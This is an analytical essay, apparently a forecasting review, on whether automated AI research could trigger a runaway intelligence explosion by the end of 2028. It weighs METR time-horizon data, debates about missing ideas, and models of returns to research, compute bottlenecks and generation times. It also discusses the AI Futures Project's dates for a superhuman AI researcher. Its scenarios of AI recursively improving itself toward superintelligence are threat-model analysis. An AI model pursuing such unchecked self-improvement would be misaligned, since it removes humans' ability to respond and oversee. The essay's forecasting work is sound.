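Week-long tasks are expensive to test on people, so most of the human completion times in METR's new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in such times matter. If they were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92. The doubling time is much more reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which is a possible source of bias.

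A test also loses precision when a model can do almost everything in it. In March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The longer tasks in the November version help, but they make the estimates rely more on guessed times.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with task length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean capabilities have improved at a steady rate.

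Judgement is hard to quantify. A computer can test whether a program works, but a person has to decide whether an evaluation is well designed, and experts may disagree. It can take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

### Real work inside the companies

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real jobs difficult, such as vague instructions and missing context. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures OpenAI has published on its own researchers' tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and, without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed about 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. A company can usually measure whether inference code works and how fast it is, so a lack of research taste can't be the only obstacle.

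Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At Google, AI completes real tasks of about nine minutes 80% of the time. At OpenAI, the equivalent task length is 16 minutes after an adjustment. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predicted.

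The gap is probably real, since OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But the 80% threshold may make it look larger than it is. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign are impossible as described, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80%. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his analysis.

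OpenAI's numbers suggest that task length is not the main difficulty. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, success falls only from 80% to 46% when tasks become eleven times as long, from 16 minutes to about three hours. Many failures must then have a cause that is also present in short tasks. Missing context and unreliability would both fit, and companies might fix these gradually without a new kind of AI. Naam's figures support a later date for AI doing research alone more than they support the need for a breakthrough.

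### Can today's systems have new ideas?

Alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks something more basic is missing. He debated the question with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at around 50%. He admitted that his median date for superintelligence had moved between a few years and a few decades away, depending on whom he had talked to most recently.

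Benson-Tilsen distinguishes having an idea from copying one. Children work out for themselves what a chair is, more or less, and then learn the word for it. It doesn't matter that others had the concept first. He thinks language models mostly take over concepts from human text and can't form new ones in this way. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A powerful mind depends on many ideas about how to learn and think.
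2. Evolution found those ideas through an enormous search, and people have rediscovered only a few.
3. Today's AI does poorly on truly new problems and needs far more data than a person, so its successes are weak evidence that it contains the rest.

Benson-Tilsen thinks people with short timelines are relying on induction. AI keeps learning to do more tasks, so they expect it to handle truly new ones soon. He asks what justifies that expectation.

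His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, responds to people who can't see any remaining obstacle. He argues that a bridge doesn't stand merely because nobody can think of a reason for it to fall; somebody has to design it. He also rejects the argument that AI must be close because companies are increasing computing power quickly. That argument works only if every necessary input is growing, and the number of people thinking deeply about the nature of intelligence is growing much more slowly.

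Demski agreed in 2025 that language models were bad at new problems, but did not think the weakness was permanent. Companies had already changed their training methods twice to get past the limits of the old ones. Models trained only to imitate text could at best match what people write. From 2022, companies also trained them on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. From 2024, they trained models on problems that a computer can grade, where human ability sets no limit.

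An audience member compared this to whack-a-mole: Demski might have an answer to each weakness that anyone named, but there would always be another. Demski replied that AI companies can keep trying, because they lose only time when an experiment fails. AI also doesn't have to overcome every weakness to speed up research. If it becomes good enough at research, it can take over the work of fixing the weaknesses that remain.

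The results of 2026 favour Demski on this point. In the dialogue, he said that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical mistake, and that newer models only made the mistakes harder to find. Both men accepted this weakness as real, but a little over a year later it had largely gone, and AI was proving theorems that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades.

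In the earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen answers that when AI does something impressive, we should conclude partly that AI is more intelligent than we thought and partly that the task needed less intelligence. This is reasonable. Chess programs, for example, beat the world champion decades ago without being good at much else. But if we treat every success mainly as evidence about the task, no success can count against the theory. A fair test needs an achievement named in advance, such as a new mathematical concept that other mathematicians adopt. AI has not clearly passed a test like that, and its evaluation designs suggest it still falls short.

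Even if Benson-Tilsen is right about new ideas, AI could still take over AI research, because according to Patel much of the field's progress comes from recombining existing ideas. METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead at Anthropic, but a shortage of new ideas might not show up as a bottleneck while people are still supplying them.

Benson-Tilsen's own estimates are also too high to rule out an early date. In the earlier essay, he gave AGI a 3–10% chance within about 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075, and called these very rough guesses. Spread evenly, 3% over 15 years is 0.4% for any two years, and 10% over 10 years is 2%. He mainly argues that people are too confident that AGI will come soon, which is compatible with taking a small chance seriously.

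### A different kind of AI

Byrnes also thinks something is missing, but draws a much more alarming conclusion. He believes that the human brain uses a fairly simple learning method that AI researchers haven't found, and that once an AI system using that method does anything impressive that language models can't, superintelligence will be zero to thirty person-years of research away. If 300 researchers could divide thirty person-years of work perfectly, they would finish in about five weeks. According to Byrnes, *AI 2027* assumes that the same progress takes millions of person-years.

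Go gives some idea of what he has in mind. AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself, without copying human games. In one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours. But researchers had already been improving Go programs for many years, and the earlier programs had taken longer to pass through much of the human range.

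The main objection, which resembles Christiano's argument about take-off, is that researchers will probably first find an inefficient version of the new method that needs enormous numbers of chips to do anything useful. Companies would then combine it with language models and improve it over months or years, so it would arrive more gradually than Byrnes expects. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely appear in one sudden step that somebody could have taken years earlier, though he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

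AI's successes in mathematics don't refute Byrnes, who never claimed that language models were useless. But they make it less likely that a small group will find the new method in a world that AI has barely changed, as he envisions. Language models already write code and run experiments for researchers, so they could help people find the method sooner and test it faster. They may also make the method harder to notice early, because the more language models can do, the further a rival method must develop before it does something that they can't.

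### Later, but perhaps faster

If AI needs a further breakthrough before it can do AI research alone, an early take-off is less likely. But the take-off could be faster when it comes, because more chips and better AI systems would be available by then. These two effects push the probability of a take-off by the end of 2028 in opposite directions.

The probabilities in the table below are invented. As before, breakthroughs arrive once every five years on average, but here the missing ideas must arrive within 18 months to leave time for a take-off. The last row replaces that rate with a guess based on Byrnes's expectation of 5 to 25 years.

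| What is missing | AI takes over AI research in time | Take-off then finishes by the end of 2028 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| One idea, which could come at any time | 26% | 60% | 16% |
| Three ideas, which could come at any time | 0.4% | 60% | 0.2% |
| One idea, probably at least five years away | 2% | 60% | 1% |

If exactly one idea is missing and it could come at any time, the total hardly changes, because the faster take-off makes up for the delay. To get close to 1%, a sceptic has to show that several ideas are missing or that the one missing idea is years away. Benson-Tilsen argues that several are missing and Byrnes that the wait will be long, but neither has strong enough evidence to rule out the other rows.

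The results of 2026 make the first row more likely than it was a year earlier, because language models overcame a weakness that had looked fundamental and began to improve at judgement. If that row is right, a fast take-off depends mostly on how much automated researchers could achieve with the chips they have.

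## Would automated research speed itself up until it ran away?

Suppose a company has automated its AI research and can't get any more chips. Any further acceleration has to come from a loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three stages:

1. Better AI means more research labour, because the company can run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips.
2. More labour adds to total research effort, which also includes the computing power that experiments take up.
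3. More effort produces better AI, and the loop starts again.

A loop like this doesn't have to accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* compares it to an economy, which uses some of its output to build the machines that produce more output. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. Neither loop has run away. The AI loop will run away only if each improvement speeds up research enough to more than offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

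### A model with one number

The simplest model measures AI software by its efficiency, S, which is how many AI researchers of a fixed ability the company can run on its chips. If E is all the research effort so far, then

S = E^r.

The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort, E. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the rate at which the company adds to E, because it can run twice as many AI researchers.

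Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, and the company has twice as many researchers to supply it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if it is below 1, they get longer.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes two months |
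| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 9 years |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 13 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 7 months |

With r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and an endless series of doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first. With r = 2, the series would take about three and a half times as long as the first. Efficiency can't become infinite, so the model has to break down before the series ends. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, may be a more realistic limit. In his 2023 work on take-off, Davidson put the chance of a runaway from software alone at about 65%, and guessed that it would improve efficiency a hundred- to a thousandfold before it faded.

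The two months in the table are a guess based on the past rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months. If automation immediately made research four or five times as fast, the next doubling would take about two months.

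The model simplifies by assuming that r never changes, that experiments need no extra chips, and that the company can use an improvement as soon as somebody finds it. It also counts only copies of the same researcher, although AI could get smarter as well as cheaper to run. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), therefore calls it a model of an efficiency explosion. He also considers it something of a lower bound, because a company could always work on intelligence instead.

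But more copies may help less than the model assumes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. Suppose people have to do 5% of the tasks, and extra work on the others can't make up for them at all. If the human researchers spend all their time on that 5%, research can go at most 20 times as fast, however many AI researchers do the rest. For research to go faster than that, AI has to become capable enough to take over some of the 5%. This limit would still apply to a company that automates nearly all of its research, but a SAR would mostly have got past it, because it needs no human help.

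### What is r?

Daniel Eth and Davidson set out the case for a runaway from software in March 2025. They argue that automation would let better software add researchers, which it hasn't done so far because the researchers were people. With a fixed number of people and returns to research of r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take 1.78 times as long as the one before, and progress would slow down. If AI does the research, with the same returns, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long, and progress speeds up. Software could therefore run away in the future even though it never has before, provided r is above 1.

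Eth and Davidson thought a runaway was plausible, but the historical estimates of r are too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all give a substantial probability that r is above 1, but none rules out a value below 1.

One difficulty in estimating r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is measuring the effort. Efficiency has risen 700-fold since 2019, which is about 9.5 doublings. If cumulative effort grew 100-fold over the same period, it doubled 6.6 times, and r is 9.5 ÷ 6.6, or 1.4. If effort grew 1,000-fold, r is 0.95. Both effort figures are invented, but different ways of measuring effort can easily produce a gap that large. The number of researchers has grown much more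 slowly than the number of chips running their experiments. Counting published papers misses ideas that came from other fields, and counting only a company's own staff and chips misses what it learned from universities.

Progress in software is hard to measure too. The estimates rely on average growth rates and often assume that software improved at a constant pace, which hides any acceleration. The post concludes that targeted experiments would help more than further argument about these data.

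Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that past returns won't apply to an automated company, because the more agents a company assigns to a problem, the more they repeat one another's work and get in each other's way. It cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who believed in a "complexity brake," meaning that the better science understands intelligence, the harder the next advance becomes.

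The complexity brake alone is no reason to expect a lower r than in the past, because researchers have always faced it and the estimates already include its effect. Repetition is a more serious objection, since no company has ever had a million researchers. Suppose r would be 1.25 if twice as many researchers working at once always produced twice as much. If they produced only 1.5 times as much, r would fall to 0.73, and progress would slow down instead of running away. Companies might avoid some of this waste by using their extra computing power to run fewer researchers faster.

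### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, but they might learn more from the same number of chips by choosing experiments more carefully, designing them better, or running smaller ones. The main dispute about the feedback loop is how much they could gain this way.

Economists describe how easily labour can replace chips with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace chips. If it is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually stops further labour from helping. The table shows how much faster research would go in an example where the supply of chips is fixed and chips initially matter as much as labour.

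| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If a company responds by using far more computing per researcher, it can probably replace one with the other fairly easily. On this reading of the data, σ is about 2.6, and a limited supply of chips would not be a major obstacle to research speeding itself up.

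But the leading models were also growing, so a realistic test of a new idea took more computing each year. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, this time counting how many experiments close to the size of the leading models a company could afford. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet spending still shifted from staff to computing, as if companies could not do without the experiments. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

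It's hard to choose between these results because the data are so thin. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

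If σ is above 1, research runs away whenever r is above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, research can run away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off a runaway without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Redwood Research's formula from the discussion of uplift is the case in between, where σ is exactly 1. It gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 1.46. A runaway then requires r above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.22 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times. With r = 2, the doublings still get shorter, but only by about 3% each time.

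### What the speed-up at Anthropic says about chips

Some newer evidence comes from METR, which estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Training compute did not start growing faster, so a large increase in labour seems to have helped without a matching increase in chips. Davidson first wrote, in an update published on 12 November 2026, that this "rules out" strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. By 18 November he had revised the update to claim only that the speed-up counts against the most extreme view, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too.

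The softer wording is better, because METR had to guess how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Davidson also thinks that the more plausible views were always those on which chips start to matter later, and the speed-up doesn't test them. Imagine a company where

speed of algorithmic research = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ labour).

With four times the labour, the company's algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, the overall pace doubles, much as METR estimated for Anthropic. But however many AI researchers the company runs, its algorithmic research can never go more than five times as fast as it did originally, so its overall pace can never exceed about 3.7 times the original. Someone who measured only the first doubling couldn't tell whether the company had such a limit.

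Chips could also limit progress by limiting the size of training runs. Some algorithms may show their advantages only in very large runs, so researchers may keep finding improvements partly because the runs keep growing. If so, good ideas would become scarcer once the company could no longer make its runs larger. METR didn't find a bottleneck in the coming year, but Davidson takes this as only slight evidence against the idea, because METR wasn't confident.

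### Every trip around the loop takes time

A company must train a new AI model before using it for research. The simple model leaves out this delay. With r = 2 and a first doubling of two months, the seventh doubling would take about a week, much less than the three months it now takes to train a leading AI model.

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, meaning that capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date. Each generation improves the AI by a finite amount, so reaching infinity would take infinitely many generations. These can all fit before a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they start at three months and halve each time, they all fit into six months. If they instead shrink to a half, a third and a quarter of the original length,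 and so on, their total grows without limit, so capability cannot reach infinity by any fixed date.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets the condition in 1985. Suppose computing speeds double every two years and AIs do all the research. After the first doubling, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series of doublings is over within four years.

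Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can in reality get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds are already fast. For example, an agent might take seconds to rewrite the software that manages its own work. But rewriting that software repeatedly without changing the model would soon stop helping. Improving how the model is trained takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

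Eth and Davidson considered one way around this, which is to use some of the gains in training efficiency to make training shorter. If training becomes 16 times as efficient, for example, a company could use a factor of four to train a better model and the other factor of four to finish sooner, cutting a three-month run to about three weeks. They don't suggest that training could keep getting shorter forever, and Ord expects training times to reach a minimum.

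A take-off doesn't need a vertical asymptote, though. Suppose each generation takes three months, but the first improves efficiency 2-fold, the next 4-fold, then 8-fold and 16-fold. After a year, efficiency has risen 1,024-fold (2 × 4 × 8 × 16). Growth like this is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Economists' models usually leave out this possibility because they treat progress as continuous and assume a formula in which any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord thinks that when generations take a fixed amount of time, growth without an asymptote is the normal result of increasing returns.

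He considers it plausible for an intelligence explosion to have several phases. Progress starts exponential at a human pace and accelerates as AI shortens each generation. When generation times stop falling, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster, until the AI approaches some limit and levels off. If generations take three months, then six weeks, and then never less than a month, and each one doubles efficiency, the first year brings a 512-fold improvement. Each later year brings about a 4,000-fold improvement until the AI nears the limit.

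Training time therefore makes a literal singularity unlikely, but it rules out a take-off by the end of 2028 only if the gain from each generation is also modest. If a company trained four generations in 2028 and each were only twice as efficient as the last, the total gain would be 16-fold.

### Where would it stop?

Ord lists several limits that an intelligence explosion could reach, some well short of the greatest possible intelligence. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a ceiling far below what another technology could achieve. The AI may also lack training data for some skills, especially those that people find hard to put into words.

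Even unlimited efficiency might not produce an AI that is better than people at everything, because more computing power may not help as much on tasks whose results nobody can reliably grade. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving AI algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become extremely good at the narrow ones while the broad ones improve much more slowly.

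AI could also become good at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, and the remaining kinds would then limit how much automated research could speed itself up. If those kinds require research judgement, the lack of it, which now delays full automation, could later end the take-off.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

The model with r describes a company that has already automated its research. Two works from September 2026 instead assess how strong the loop was at that time, when AI mostly helped people do research.

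Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) and ask whether progress would accelerate if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Ideas get harder to find as AI improves, so research has to become more productive just to maintain the pace. They calculate that research productivity has to rise by at least 15% for every point the index gains. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that it has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. AI's effect on research productivity would therefore have to be about 1.7 times as strong (15 ÷ 9) to maintain the pace of progress without growth in outside inputs.

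A much larger shortfall appears in Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published 12 days later. Naam concluded that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away." His diagram of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model. If the break-even point is 15% per index point, a loop that is five to ten times too weak adds only

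15% ÷ 10 = 1.5% to 15% ÷ 5 = 3%

per point. That is far below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. One likely reason for the gap is that Naam thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate how useful AI is for real research.

METR's findings, published in November after both works, allow a rough check. At the later slope on METR's graph, about 29 points a year, the three figures imply very different increases in research productivity over the year to October 2026.

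| Strength of the loop | Gain in research productivity per index point | Gain over 29 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naam's conclusion, in terms of the 15% threshold | 1.5% to 3% | 1.5 to 2.4 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues' estimate | 9% | 12 times |
| Break-even | 15% | 58 times |

The later estimates of labour uplift at Anthropic are mostly well above Naam's range. Redwood Research's formula gives about 4.2 for the part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, Cotra's calculation gives about 10, and the staff polls gave about 12. If uplift started from nothing in October 2025, these figures correspond to about 5%, 8% and 9% per point. The loop would then have to be between 1.7 and 3 times as strong to sustain itself, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's.

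This check overstates the loop's strength in two ways. AI was already helping researchers somewhat in October 2025, so the gain over the year was smaller than the table assumes. When chips are scarce, speeding up researchers also raises research output by a smaller factor. On the other hand, an average over the year hides any recent increase. A rise from Kwa's estimate of 2.5 in the spring to Cotra's 10 in October would mean 11% or 12% per point, not far below the threshold. But those two estimates use different methods, so part of the rise may not be real.

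METR's findings also conflict with Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, since there now are some, at least at Anthropic. The findings don't refute his point that maintaining the pace has taken exponentially more resources, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips during the period METR studied. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress while other inputs keep growing.

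Davidson reaches a similar view by going through each stage of the loop. He now thinks the first stage, from better AI to more research labour, is much stronger than he had believed, because labour rose very quickly while the index rose by only about two years' worth of progress. The second stage, from labour to total effort, looks slightly stronger to him. The third, from effort to better AI, also looks slightly stronger, since part of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier.

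If progress doubled without much help from AI, a given amount of research must have produced more progress than before, unless Anthropic greatly increased its hiring or its computing for experiments. That strengthens the third stage, and automated research would benefit too. Someone who thinks Anthropic simply found a better training method should therefore still raise their estimate of r a little, though perhaps less if the method was a one-off discovery.

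Davidson calls all this definite but far from overwhelming evidence for accelerating progress, and thinks the outcome "could still go either way". He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project appears to be.

Better measurements would help, but Ord shows that a loop can be above the threshold now and fall below it later, or the reverse, so measurements over a limited range can't establish whether an explosion will happen. A company that measured r = 1.3 over the last three doublings would have good reason to expect the next one to be shorter, but would know much less about the tenth. Cunningham and colleagues say that the strength of the loop has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, though by Ord's reasoning a company that crossed the threshold could not be sure of staying above it.

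### A take-off without a runaway

Research can be dangerously fast without speeding itself up. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast but no faster. The world would get a decade of ordinary progress every year, with much less time to respond to each new system. In the first version of his update, Davidson expected automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if progress didn't keep accelerating, and added, "we can't handle that".

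Smith (2026), an economics writer who had published Naam's article on his blog, makes a related argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* He doubts that the explosion should be at the centre of the debate about AI safety, because he thinks AI is improving so rapidly that it will probably be strongly superhuman in most areas soon, with or without an explosion.

For a take-off by a particular date, a constant speed-up is enough if the remaining distance is short. Let G be the number of years it would take to get from a SAR to superintelligence at the pace just before automation. If automation makes progress k times as fast and there is no further acceleration, the take-off lasts

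G ÷ k years.

With a threefold speed-up, the take-off lasts a year or less if G is at most three years, and with a tenfold speed-up, if G is at most ten years. So a sceptic who is sure that r is below 1 can rule out a fast take-off only if they also have reason to think that superintelligence is further away than that.

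## What do the forecasting models say about 2027 and 2028?

Whether a take-off can finish by the end of 2028 depends partly on when it starts, and the AI Futures Project builds models to estimate that date. In the project's update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. All but one gave a date in 2027. The exception, which extrapolates from Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, gave mid-2028.

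All the dates assume no large deliberate slowdown. The group rushed the update out because it considered the subject urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

### From "twice as fast" to 1.7

From METR's doubled pace and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. The arithmetic is short if we start from the slope ratio of 1.9 that METR measured on Anthropic's capabilities index:

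1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Starting from exactly 2 would give 1.8. If AI's 80% share of the doubling is instead calculated multiplicatively, the answer is 2^0.8, or 1.74. These choices matter much less than the uncertainty in METR's two numbers.

| Overall pace, relative to the past | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 50% | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
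| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2 | 2.6 |

The first and last rows are the ends of METR's range, and the 50% column is only for comparison. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the update, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that there is far stronger public evidence for the 1.9 than for the 80% or the 1.7.

The group also concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to make as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. But algorithms are only part of overall progress, and an improvement has to go into a training run before it shows up in a model. To make the comparison, the group therefore reproduced the scenario's approximate path in its current model, and found that the overall pace reached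 1.7 in about April 2027.

### The methods and their dates

| Method | What it projects forward | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | How much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | How much of Anthropic's research is automated, and how fully | Late 2027 |
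| Uplift per index point | How much more each further point of capability speeds up research | July to December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software research | Some time in 2027 |
| Full AI Futures Model, given a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | Simulated futures that match that pace | February 2027 |
| The same, also given a pace of 1.2 in May 2026 | Simulated futures that match both | Later than February 2027 |

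The research-taste method estimates when AI will choose experiments as well as the best human researchers. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The method assumes that progress continues at its recent, faster pace and that further automation adds nothing. To illustrate with invented inputs, suppose that AI now has the taste of a median researcher, that the best researcher is three standard deviations better, and that AI used to gain two standard deviations a year. AI would take 18 months to catch up at the old pace, but about nine and a half months at 1.9 times that pace. The faster pace brings the date forward by most of a year without any feedback loop.

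Its weak point is that nobody has a good scale for research taste. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, mentioned preliminary results in August from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. But those tasks had checkable answers, unlike the evaluation designs on which models did badly in METR's tests.

The labour-uplift method starts from Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and assumes that this speed-up keeps growing exponentially. Lifland and colleagues think the resulting date could be too early if employees exaggerate the speed-up, or too late if growth becomes faster than exponential as AI takes over more of the work.

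Anthropic has also published a graph of how much of its research is done at each level of automation, from AI helping a little to AI doing nearly everything. Extending those trends gives a date of late 2027, again without allowing for automation speeding up the rest. A trend in the number of automated tasks can mislead near the end, because the last few per cent may be the hardest decisions to automate.

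In the fourth method, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) multiplies research uplift by a factor that seems to have been growing. If each point adds 5% to uplift, a 29-point rise over a year multiplies uplift by about 4. If the gain per point climbs steadily from 5% to 10% during that year, uplift grows about eightfold. Lifland and colleagues assume that the recent rise in the gain per point continues in a straight line. They get December 2027 if they trust the employees' reports, and July 2027 if they assume that AI contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier, so that the whole speed-up happened within twelve months.

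In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence arrives in around a year if software research can keep accelerating by itself. A SAR would have to come before that, so the group infers 2027. That date depends heavily on software research accelerating this way, and Davidson is undecided about whether it would.

The full AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, with different values for the unknown inputs. To use METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which the AI-driven pace in November 2026 matched 1.7. The median date for a SAR in these was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a pace of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution was then growing more slowly going into 2027. It grows three and a half times if the pace rises from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November (0.2 to 0.7), compared with sevenfold if the pace starts at 1.1 (0.1 to 0.7).

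### Superintelligence within a year?

On 6 November, four days before the update, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She reasoned that as AI improves, it will speed researchers up more, and they will then improve AI even faster. She thought METR's findings, read naively, implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected.

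The extrapolation depends on whether the speed-up compounds. The table shows how much progress a company would make in the next year, starting from a doubled pace.

| What happens to the pace | Progress in the next year, in years at the old pace |
| --- | --- |
| It stays at twice the old pace | 2 |
| It doubles every six months | 4.3 |
| It doubles every three months | 10.8 |

If superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace, only the scenario in the last row reaches it in time. If it is four years away, doubling every six months is enough. We can't tell from METR's data which row to expect, because they show roughly one doubling, part of which had causes other than AI.

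Cotra's account of labour uplift gives a reason to doubt that progress will compound automatically. Uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice the old pace, and it has to rise faster still for the pace to double again. It may well do so, but the strength of this feedback loop is an open question. The extrapolation, which Cotra fairly calls naive, assumes that the loop is strong enough.

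### One company behind most of the dates

The six methods give similar dates, but they amount to fewer than six independent pieces of evidence because several rely on information from Anthropic or METR. The research-taste method uses the steeper trend that METR measured at Anthropic. The full model uses the 1.7 figure, derived from METR's estimate of the pace and its guess about AI's share. Two methods use what Anthropic's employees say about their own productivity, and another uses Anthropic's graph of its own automation. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR misread the redacted evidence, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

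The people behind the forecasts also overlap. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for help with the modelling. This isn't improper in such a small field, but it means her extrapolation isn't an outside check on theirs.

The group's earlier forecasts show that agreement between methods can mean little. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the Automated Coder in three ways, by extrapolating the length of task AI can do, the speed-up AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The dates were surprisingly similar, which they took as "a somewhat encouraging sign". Less than three months later, they were revising those forecasts sharply. The dates agreed partly because they had used their own judgement to choose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged at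 the time that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

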